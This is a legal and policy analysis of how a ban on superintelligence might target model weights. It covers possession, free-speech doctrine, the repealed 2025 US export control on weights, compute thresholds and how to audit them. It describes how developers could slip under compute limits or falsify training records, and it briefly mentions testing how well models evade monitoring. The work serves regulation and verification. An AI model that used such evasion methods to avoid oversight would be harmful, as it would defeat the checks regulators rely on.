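A legislature can avoid the dispute over whether weights are goods by naming weights in the statute. The ControlAI draft does so in its forfeiture clause, which covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that someone used to develop or run a superintelligence, or that resulted from doing so. The clause's list of examples begins with model weights, parameters and partially trained models. A defendant could not argue, as Aleynikov did, that the statute doesn't cover something intangible. A weight-based ban would use the same words in its definition of what is forbidden, rather than in its sentencing provisions. In 2025, the US government instead controlled exports of weights by classifying them as technology.

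A ban that names weights would also need to define what it means to possess them. Criminal law has addressed this question more fully than property law. In *R v Porter* (2006), a case about indecent images, the Court of Appeal asked whether the defendant had custody or control of the files. It held that people generally no longer possess images they have deleted and cannot retrieve. A ban could adapt this test by providing that a person possesses weights if they can copy them, run them or have them deleted.

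That definition would also help with the earlier cloud host example. A company that rents space on the host's disks can do all three, so it possesses its checkpoints wherever the disks are. The host also possesses them, because it can delete them, though Parliament could exempt hosts that report their suspicions.

### Weights as speech

A US ban could not avoid the First Amendment through its wording. The amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and developers would argue that a weight file is speech, starting with two cases about encryption.

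In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The government treated the program as a weapon that needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and that they gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew this opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

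In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court accepted the government's point that code makes a machine do something, but compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

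The comparison fits weights badly because training sets them, whereas a composer chooses each note and a programmer writes each line. No engineer can read a trillion weights and learn what the developer meant to say. The *Bernstein* majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and left open whether the protection extended to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. In 2001 the Second Circuit did protect object code, in a case about software that unlocked DVDs, but it reasoned that instructions count as speech if they convey information a human can understand. It still upheld the ban on posting the software, because the ban targeted what the code did.

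Developers have better arguments that weights are speech than the comparison with source code. The Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records, that creating and sharing information is speech, and a weight file is information. Companies also make deliberate choices about how a model should answer, and researchers publish weights so that others can study them. But courts may doubt that even a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech.

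If a court decided that weights are not speech, the government would need only a rational reason for the ban, which is easy to show. If it followed *Junger*, it would apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show that the ban serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden much more speech than necessary. A law that singled out weights because of the ideas they express would face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

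Of the three tests in the specimen clause, the compute test is the easiest to defend as neutral because it ignores what a model outputs. Its weakness is fit, because it also covers harmless models. The government would have to explain why it could not test models before banning them, and could cite Hernández's point about bans that come too late.

The capability test is safe from a free-speech challenge when it concerns hacking or running a laboratory, but more vulnerable when the schedule lists persuasion, because a model persuades people with words. ControlAI seems to have seen the same problem in British law. Its definition of manipulation excludes persuading people to do something that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression. The stakes are lower in Britain, where a court can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention but cannot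 strike it down.

Listing models by name gives officials the most discretion, and discretion was what the *Bernstein* majority objected to in the licensing rules. But a law that names its target can still be constitutional. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that named TikTok and would ban it in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as content-neutral, and gave weight to the government's evidence on national security. A ban that Congress wrote with similar findings would be easier to defend in court than a list that an official could extend at will.

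The act that a ban forbids matters as much as the legal test a court applies. Publishing weights is the closest to speech, and a developer of open-weight models would make the best claimant, particularly if the file were already on thousands of computers and the ban could no longer keep it secret. A company that trains a model and keeps the weights to itself has communicated them to nobody, so it would have to argue that making them is expression. Training and running models are industrial processes that use a lot of electricity, and a court would probably allow a legislature to forbid them above some limit.

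### Where the physical facts still count

Weights are not goods, but the tangibility argument keeps some force because nobody can use them without equipment. A two-terabyte model needs at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Weights are always stored on a physical medium that someone normally controls, so an inspector has something to seize and a prosecutor normally has someone to charge with possession.

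Seizing plutonium takes it out of circulation, but seizing a drive of model weights removes only one copy, so the comparison between the two fails here. A court that orders a company to delete its weights cannot tell from the drive whether other copies exist. A prosecutor can prove that someone held banned weights on a given day, but it is much harder to prove that nobody holds them now.

The constitutional argument also favours building the ban around equipment. Its main offences should be training and running banned weights, followed by possessing them, with publication in a separate clause. If a court struck down the publication clause, the rest of the ban could remain in force.

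## The 2025 US export control on model weights

American export law covers technology as well as goods, so the US government could restrict weights without a court first deciding whether they are goods. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department placed export controls on the weights of the largest closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued them in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule deals mostly with chips, but it also contains a legal definition of weights much like the one in the specimen clause.

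The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it repealed the rule in November 2026.

### What 4E091 covered

The Commerce Control List listed model weights under the code 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology. The entry covered "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'". A note defined parameters as any value learned during training, including weights and biases.

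Like the specimen clause, 4E091 left out the architecture. The bureau reasoned that architectures are often public, and that copying one can be much easier than training new weights. Someone who stole everything except the weights would have a model that produced nonsense, and would need thousands of advanced chips to train replacement weights. Someone with the weights could also remove the developer's safeguards more easily.

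The entry used a training compute threshold rather than a capability test or a list of named models. The bureau called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected models trained above the threshold to make threats to national security significantly easier to carry out.

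### Which operations counted

The count included the first large training run and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but excluded collecting and curating the data. The rule explained the arithmetic with a single layer of a network that has N weights. For each piece of training data, the computer performs 2N operations to produce an output and 4N more to work out the corrections. Over D pieces of data, that comes to

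training operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model with a trillion weights, the formula reaches 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

A developer could try to avoid the limit through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It could use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, then export only the smaller one. To address this, if more than 10% of the smaller model's training operations used unpublished data from another model, the rule added the operations used to generate that data to the smaller model's count. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the rule added the operations used to train that model too.

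Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large private model and 2 × 10²⁵ to train a small one that learns mainly from the large model's answers. The US rule counts both, so the small model's total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁶ and its weights need a licence. The small model would be legal under the specimen clause, because that clause's compute test adds up only the stages of a model's own training. A drafter could fix this by copying the American note.

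The note works best inside a single company. A firm that pays to use a competitor's chatbot and trains on its answers usually cannot know how many operations went into the competitor's model. The rule also used the 10% limit to decide whether to count at all, so a developer who kept the generated text just below it would add nothing to the total.

### Licences for the whole world

The rule required a licence to export covered weights to any country, move them from one foreign country to another, or pass them to someone else within a foreign country. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the rule exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan.

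If the company receiving the weights, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered outside the listed countries, officials would review the application under a presumption of denial. Brazil, India, Poland and Switzerland were not on the list. The bureau justified this strictness on the grounds that weights are easy to copy. A terrorist group that obtained them once could have the model's abilities permanently, and it would be difficult to stop the file from spreading further.

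The only licence exception for weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let companies headquartered in the listed countries receive covered weights without a licence if they stored them securely. It also covered these companies' sites in other countries, except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American company could therefore keep its weights in a Brazilian data centre without a licence, but a Brazilian company would have needed a licence to receive the same weights there, and would probably not have got one.

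The storage conditions included guards or intrusion alarms with a 15-minute response time, background checks on staff, and server rooms without windows. The weights had to be on devices that held no other organisation's data. Operators also had to limit the rate at which information could leave through any connection that gave access to the weights. If the weights could leak through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, secured interface. A two-terabyte file would take six months to leak at about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slow even for a home internet connection.

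The rule put no new restrictions on using models remotely. A customer in São Paulo could send questions to a covered model through an app or a paid API, as long as the weights stayed where they were. The bureau chose this deliberately because it wanted to spread the economic benefits of AI while controlling where the weights were stored. This limits the rule's usefulness as a template for a superintelligence ban, where the danger comes from running the model at all.

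### Weights trained abroad and in the cloud

A control on American exports alone would not have covered a foreign company that trained its own model, so the bureau used a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to things made abroad with American technology. It treated the data centre as a factory, the chips and servers as its machinery, and the weights as its product. If the chips or servers were subject to American export controls, any weights they produced above the threshold were too.

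A French company that trained such a model in Paris on American-designed chips would therefore have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. Fine-tuning the weights on other hardware, or rounding them to make the file smaller, would not have removed this requirement.

Training in the United States for a foreign-owned customer raised a different problem. If the American subsidiary of an Indian company rents chips in Virginia and trains a covered model, the cloud provider can hand over the weights without exporting them, but the subsidiary can send them to its parent the same day. The bureau added this situation to its published list of "red flags", or warning signs for exporters.

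The warning applied when a provider helped train a covered model for a customer and either the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries. Under the guidance, the provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. If the weights were then exported without a licence, the provider could be found to have aided and abetted the violation. Unlike ControlAI's UK draft, the guidance did not require providers to report suspicious customers to the government.

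The rule came closest to controlling the creation of weights through its conditions on chips. Data-centre operators could apply for a special status that let them receive large numbers of advanced chips abroad. Operators with this status could not train covered models outside the listed countries, or for customers headquartered outside them, without the bureau's permission. They could still fine-tune an existing covered model with up to 25% of the operations used to train the original. A ban on training could likewise make chip sales conditional on a promise about what the buyer will train. This would work abroad only while the country imposing the condition controlled the supply of chips.

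### Why published weights stayed free

The rule did not apply to published weights, however many operations had gone into training them. American export regulations already exclude technology that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, and the bureau followed that practice. It also noted that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open-weight models to be weaker than the best closed ones. Small research groups used open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built leading translation apps on them. The bureau concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep monitoring them.

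A developer who wanted to send a powerful model to one company in Brazil faced a presumption of denial, but could put the same file on a public website for everyone, including the Chinese military. The data-centre conditions stated that nothing in them prevented the intentional publication of weights. The bureau was relying on commercial incentives, because a company that has spent heavily on training usually wants to keep its weights private. A superintelligence ban could not rely on those incentives, since nobody can recall published weights.

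Unlike the encryption rules in *Bernstein*, the diffusion rule required nobody to get permission before publishing, which reduced the constitutional risk. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. A ban that covered publication would need those protections much more than the 2025 rule did.

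### Fine-tuned open models and a rising line

The exemption also covered closed models built from open-weight ones, provided the developer added no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of its own training, or 25% of a benchmark figure if that was higher. The bureau's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the binding note in the Control List gives 2.5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of 10²⁶.

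Suppose an open-weight model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If a company privately fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above the threshold, but the new weights are exempt because the added training is within the allowance. If the company adds 3 × 10²⁵ instead, it needs a licence to export the weights.

The benchmark figure also determined when the 10²⁶ threshold would move. It was the number of operations that a developer using the best published methods would need to match the most advanced published model on a range of widely used tests. The rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than this. If the best open-weight model improved until matching it took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models below that figure would become exempt, and the allowance for fine-tuning would rise to 10²⁶. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weights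 less capable than those they could download.

Under the rule, the threshold could rise but could not fall below 10²⁶ operations, even as better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. This gave companies certainty, but it also meant that increasingly capable models could be trained without reaching the threshold.

Companies could decide for themselves whether a model was exempt, using guidance from the bureau or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or could ask the bureau to decide. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* joked that comparing one's own closed model with a published one might cause headaches or nightmares. The calculation was demanding because an exporter had to choose the tests, find the best published model, and estimate the cost of reproducing it with methods the exporter might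 never have used.

A limit that rises whenever a stronger model is published makes sense for an export control, whose purpose is to keep an advantage over rivals. It would be a serious mistake in a superintelligence ban, because a laboratory in any country could raise the limit for everyone by publishing such a model, and the ban would weaken as models became more dangerous. A drafter who copied 4E091 would have to leave out the exemption that creates this rising limit and the one for published weights.

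### Non-enforcement and repeal

On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The government's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 listed the rescission as a planned rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), but the bureau did not publish it. In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft final rule from White House review, where officials check major regulations before publication.

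Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting them. Commerce replied that it had only begun the rescission process and described how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

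GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (B-337935, 12 May 2026) accepted half of this argument. The planned rescission was not final, so Congress had nothing to review yet. But the instruction not to enforce was final, and it applied to everyone the diffusion rule covered. GAO contrasted it with the Education Department's year-long pause on penalties for missed student loan payments, during which borrowers still owed the money and interest kept building up. Commerce had set aside an entire rule, so in practice exporters no longer had to comply with it. The non-enforcement policy therefore had to go to Congress before it could take effect.

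The decision also confirmed that the diffusion rule remained "legally in effect" until Commerce completed the rescission. Commerce had told GAO that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Anyone who exported covered weights after 15 May 2025 without a licence or an exception was therefore technically breaking the law. A prosecution would have been difficult, because the exporter could point to the department's public promise not to enforce the rule. GAO has no power to order an agency to enforce a rule, so the decision did not restore the licence requirement in practice.

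The classification for weights was still in the regulations when Commerce sent its letter about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a month after the decision. The letter blocked foreign users, which the classification could not have done because it covered sending the weights abroad but not remote use.

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that the administration was preparing a "cut-down" diffusion rule. The new rule came into force on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also restores the earlier, narrower licence requirements for chip exports and adds five countries,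 including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that chips would be diverted.

The same rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). 4E091 existed only because of the diffusion rule, so the control on weights presumably ended too. As of December 2026, the United States appears to have no export control on weights defined by training compute.

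The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls the chips it covers "super intelligence (SI) chips". These processors run today's AI. If a future Act banned "superintelligence" without defining it, a company could point out that the government already uses the word for products on sale.

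### How far the precedent goes

The diffusion rule shows that a regulator can define weights in a few lines of binding text, set a limit on training compute, and say how to count towards it. An American ban could reuse the rule's Control List entry and its notes on counting with few changes. It is unclear whether the definition works, because Commerce stopped enforcement before the compliance date and the government never had to prove a disputed compute count in a prosecution.

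The rule also regulated different acts from those a ban would need to cover. The company in the earlier example, which passed 10²⁶ on the 24th day of its training run, would not have broken the rule if it was American and kept its weights in the United States. It could have trained for another year, stored a thousand copies, and sold one to an American competitor. The rule would have applied to the thief who copied checkpoint 24 only when the thief sent it abroad or gave it to a foreigner. It would have been useful then because, unlike the stolen property law in Aleynikov's case, it covered files sent over a network. A ban would also have to control creating, possessing and running the weights, and the export rule doesn't show how to regulate those acts.

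In 2018, Congress gave the executive broad powers over exports and exempted export rules from the usual duty to consult the public first. The bureau could therefore control exports of weights without a new law, and it invited comments only after the rule had taken effect. A superintelligence ban would need a new Act of Congress, because export powers would not let the government stop a company from training a model in the United States for its own use.

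An Act would be harder to repeal than a regulation, since a new administration could not repeal it alone. The administration could still tell its officials not to enforce the Act, as Commerce did with this regulation. GAO found that Commerce should have sent its non-enforcement policy to Congress first, but by then a year had passed, and the remedy was for Congress to vote against the policy, which the president could veto.

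## Training compute as the mark of banned weights

The specimen clause bans weights if their training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure 4E091 used. Drafters like this test because developers can apply it before a run begins. The test gets weaker over time because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. A breach is also hard to prove.

### Two ways to count

One way to estimate training compute is from the model, with the export rule's formula, 6 × weights × tokens. Four of the six operations go to working out the corrections, because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on both the weights and the numbers passing between layers. Training a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer could make those weights legal under the specimen clause by leaving out 3% of the text.

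Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, the formula counts only the active weights. If the model above activated an eighth of its weights for each token, training it on the same text would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the file would be just as large.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time

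Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training actually achieves, since chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second

and reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days. The company in the earlier example had faster chips. With 50,000 H100s at 40%, it would have crossed the limit on day 59 of its sixty-day run.

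The hardware method is least reliable in its estimate of utilisation. The same 29 days come to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation, which is legal, and 1.25 × 10²⁶ at 50%, which is banned. An inspector who also has a count based on the declared text can compare the two. If the text accounts for only 20 days of work but the chips ran for 29, the developer has to explain the other nine days.

### What goes into the total

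The specimen clause adds all stages of training together, but a court would still have to decide which operations belong to a stage. Reinforcement learning is the hardest case. The model attempts tasks with checkable results, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Generating an attempt takes two operations per active weight per token, and learning from it takes six. If a model with 10¹² active weights generates 10¹³ tokens of attempts and the developer trains on the best tenth, generation takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and learning takes 6 × 10²⁴. A law that counted only the operations that change the weights would leave out about three-quarters of the computation.

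Leaving out reinforcement learning altogether would be a worse mistake. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss, so they predicted text about equally well after their first large training run. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests, and most of that gain must have come from work done after pretraining.

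Using another model to write training text can also add a lot of compute. Writing 10¹³ tokens with a model that has 10¹² active weights takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the specimen's limit. The export rule counted this compute when the text exceeded a certain share, but the specimen clause leaves it out.

Developers also discard some training. Suppose the company in the earlier example discovers at the end of day 20 that a fault has spoiled the last three days, and restarts from checkpoint 17. Its chips still pass 10²⁶ on day 24, but the training behind the surviving weights does not pass it until day 27. The specimen bans weights according to the training that produced them, so the lost days should not count. But the chip logs would show an apparent offence on day 24, so the company would need good records of the restart.

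MIRI's draft agreement, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines a training run more broadly. Its definition includes large searches for good training settings if those searches update a model's parameters. A ban that counted every failed or exploratory run would be easier to check against chip logs, but two identical files could differ in legality because one developer had used more computing time on such runs.

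### Eight bits or sixteen

Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

The model-based formula gives the same total in either format, because a multiplication counts as one operation however many bits the numbers have. The hardware-based count depends on the format. In 8 bits, the 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ in about 15 days instead of 29. An inspector who knows how long the chips ran but not which format they used could be wrong by a factor of two, or by a factor of more than four on Rubin chips.

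The statute must also settle how much an 8-bit operation counts. If it counted as half a 16-bit operation, a developer could do twice as much training under the limit by switching to 8 bits. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the plain number of operations, whichever is higher. Under this rule, 10²⁴ operations in 8 bits count as 10²⁴, and the same number in 32 bits counts as 2 × 10²⁴. The specimen clause has no rule on formats, so a company just over the limit with an 8-bit run could argue that its operations should count for less.

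### Limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷

MIRI proposes the lowest limit. Its draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, with a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models. MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a cautious figure, reasoning that a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. They describe their numbers as best guesses. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale.

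The EU's AI Act is one of two laws or bills that use a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes models trained with more compute than that. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Regulators can impose extra duties on 300 models, but a ban at the same threshold would remove a large part of the commercial market.

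The American ban bill uses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations only for its temporary pause, and its permanent ban on superintelligence has no compute limit. Stan, citing the bill's official summary, reports that the pause would begin at once and cover systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

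David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has objected to a 10²⁵ FLOP cutoff in a separate debate over federal safety rules. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the cutoff would burden smaller developers, help better-funded laboratories, and sit at about one hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models. The competition argument is strong against a law whose compliance costs rich companies can absorb, but weaker against a ban that would stop those companies too.

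The repealed export control used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a US Senate bill on testing advanced AI uses the same one. The highest limit here is 10²⁷ operations, which Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed in 2025 as a cap on training.

| Limit (FLOP) | Source of the limit | Effect above it | Time to reach it with 100,000 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
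| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft agreement | New training prohibited | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Extra duties for the provider | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | US ban bill | Temporary pause | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | US export control (repealed) | Licence needed to export weights | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's proposal | Training prohibited | 292 days |

### The same ability for less compute

Among models that developers train at the same time with similar methods, more compute generally produces a more capable one. The relation shifts as developers find better architectures, training text and methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical framework that puts results from many tests on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. What took 10²⁶ FLOP would then take, two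 years later,

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If a ban still allowed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute two years from now, a developer could then legally train a model as capable as one that needs 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP today.

Estimates of how quickly the required compute falls differ widely. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which would bring 10²⁶ FLOP down to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A sixtyfold yearly gain would bring the figure down to 2.8 × 10²² FLOP in two years. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform that much computation in seven weeks. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

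These rates may not carry over to small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little at small scale and more as training runs grow. In an example with invented numbers, mixture of experts improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 times at 10²⁵. Some of the gains measured on frontier models would therefore disappear in a run of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and matching the old 10²⁶ model would take more compute than simple division suggests. A ban on large runs would also deny researchers the scale at which they find and test such improvements. Both effects would slow the weakening of a compute limit but are unlikely to stop it.

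### Frontier models under 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, who started the forum thread, Anthropic later clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning.

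Nesov's comments in that thread show how far off an informed outsider can be. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active weights and 120 training tokens per active weight, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the formula. After the disclosure, Nesov revised this to 450 billion active weights and 60 tokens per weight, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two guesses are about the same public product but fall on opposite sides of the specimen's limit.

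The specimen clause would therefore have permitted most of Anthropic's models this year. Nesov reads the disclosure as allowing that the largest, Fable and Mythos, used more than 10²⁶, and the clause would ban them if they did. A 10²⁵ limit would ban more models, but it is unclear how many, because Anthropic added that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

backslashN thought the news was very bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and this year's better methods are three times as efficient, a new model of that level would still take 10²⁶. On those guesses a limit of 10²⁶ would just about stop someone repeating Fable 5 today, and would fail to do so after the next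 improvement.

### Measuring the weights instead

Pretraining loss is an alternative measure that does not depend on the developer's records of compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone. An inspector could check a model's loss by running it on a fixed collection of text and averaging the loss over all tokens. Companies often convert the loss L into perplexity, which is eᴸ. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

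Pretraining loss reflects improvements in architecture and training text, which a compute limit misses. Its main gap is that it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index against o3's 149, according to Radar Digital. The comparison is rough because the companies measure loss on different text. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would combine tests of finished models' abilities with checks on how well the models evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

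Using loss would pose an extra difficulty for a ban on weights, because reinforcement learning changes the weights and the finished file may no longer predict ordinary text as well as it did after pretraining. Inspectors would probably need the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, which the developer may have deleted.

### Training on scattered chips

In distributed training, groups of chips in different buildings work on the same model and exchange updates over ordinary network links. The total number of operations stays roughly the same, so the specimen's compute test would still apply, but the developer may be the only one who sees the whole run. The cloud host in the earlier example knew it had rented out 50,000 chips. If the company had rented 500 from each of 100 hosts, no single host would have had much reason for suspicion.

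MIRI's draft would require groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If communication between groups added no delay, a thousand groups of 16 working together would need less than two days, or about six months for 10²⁶ operations. At 2025 prices the 16,000 chips would cost about $500 million, which a state or a large company could afford.

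Real network links slow distributed training, but Barnett says it could become a bigger problem as the techniques improve. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or, if that fails, lowering their permitted size, which would bring many more chip owners under inspection. Internet providers could also look for the traffic patterns that such training produces, though a skilled developer might disguise them.

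### Proving the total

A weights file contains no record of its training compute, and a developer can put any figure in the file's description. An inspector can count the weights but not the tokens used in training. To estimate the token count from the model's abilities, the inspector would need to know how efficient the developer's methods were, which is usually a trade secret.

Prosecutors therefore need evidence from the training itself, and the developer's own records are the easiest place to begin. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all its computing, listing the chip-hours, chip type and model for each job. They intend it to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same records would also help enforce a ban. The 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would appear as about 70 million chip-hours. They think a company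 determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, and argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. With that error, inspectors could accept a declared total of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP as legal, but not one of 9.8 × 10²⁵.

Inspectors can test such records by repeating part of the training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, lists this method alongside cryptographic proofs of training. In outline, the developer keeps its daily checkpoints, training text and settings. The inspector chooses a day at random, repeats that day's training from the previous checkpoint and checks that the result matches the next one.

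If the developer falsified ten days of a sixty-day run, rerunning three randomly chosen days would have a 43% chance of including at least one falsified day and would use 5% of the original compute. Rerunning ten days would raise the chance to 86% and the compute to a sixth. The starting weights also have to be random. If they can already predict text, they were secretly trained beforehand. The method is weaker against a developer who used an undeclared model to write the training text, because the rerun would still match perfectly.

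Evidence from the chips depends less on the developer's honesty. Inspectors can work on site at a data centre, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use and network traffic, but only if they know the data centre exists. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as compute limits fall, monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips will remain feasible, but searching for hidden chips will become intractable.

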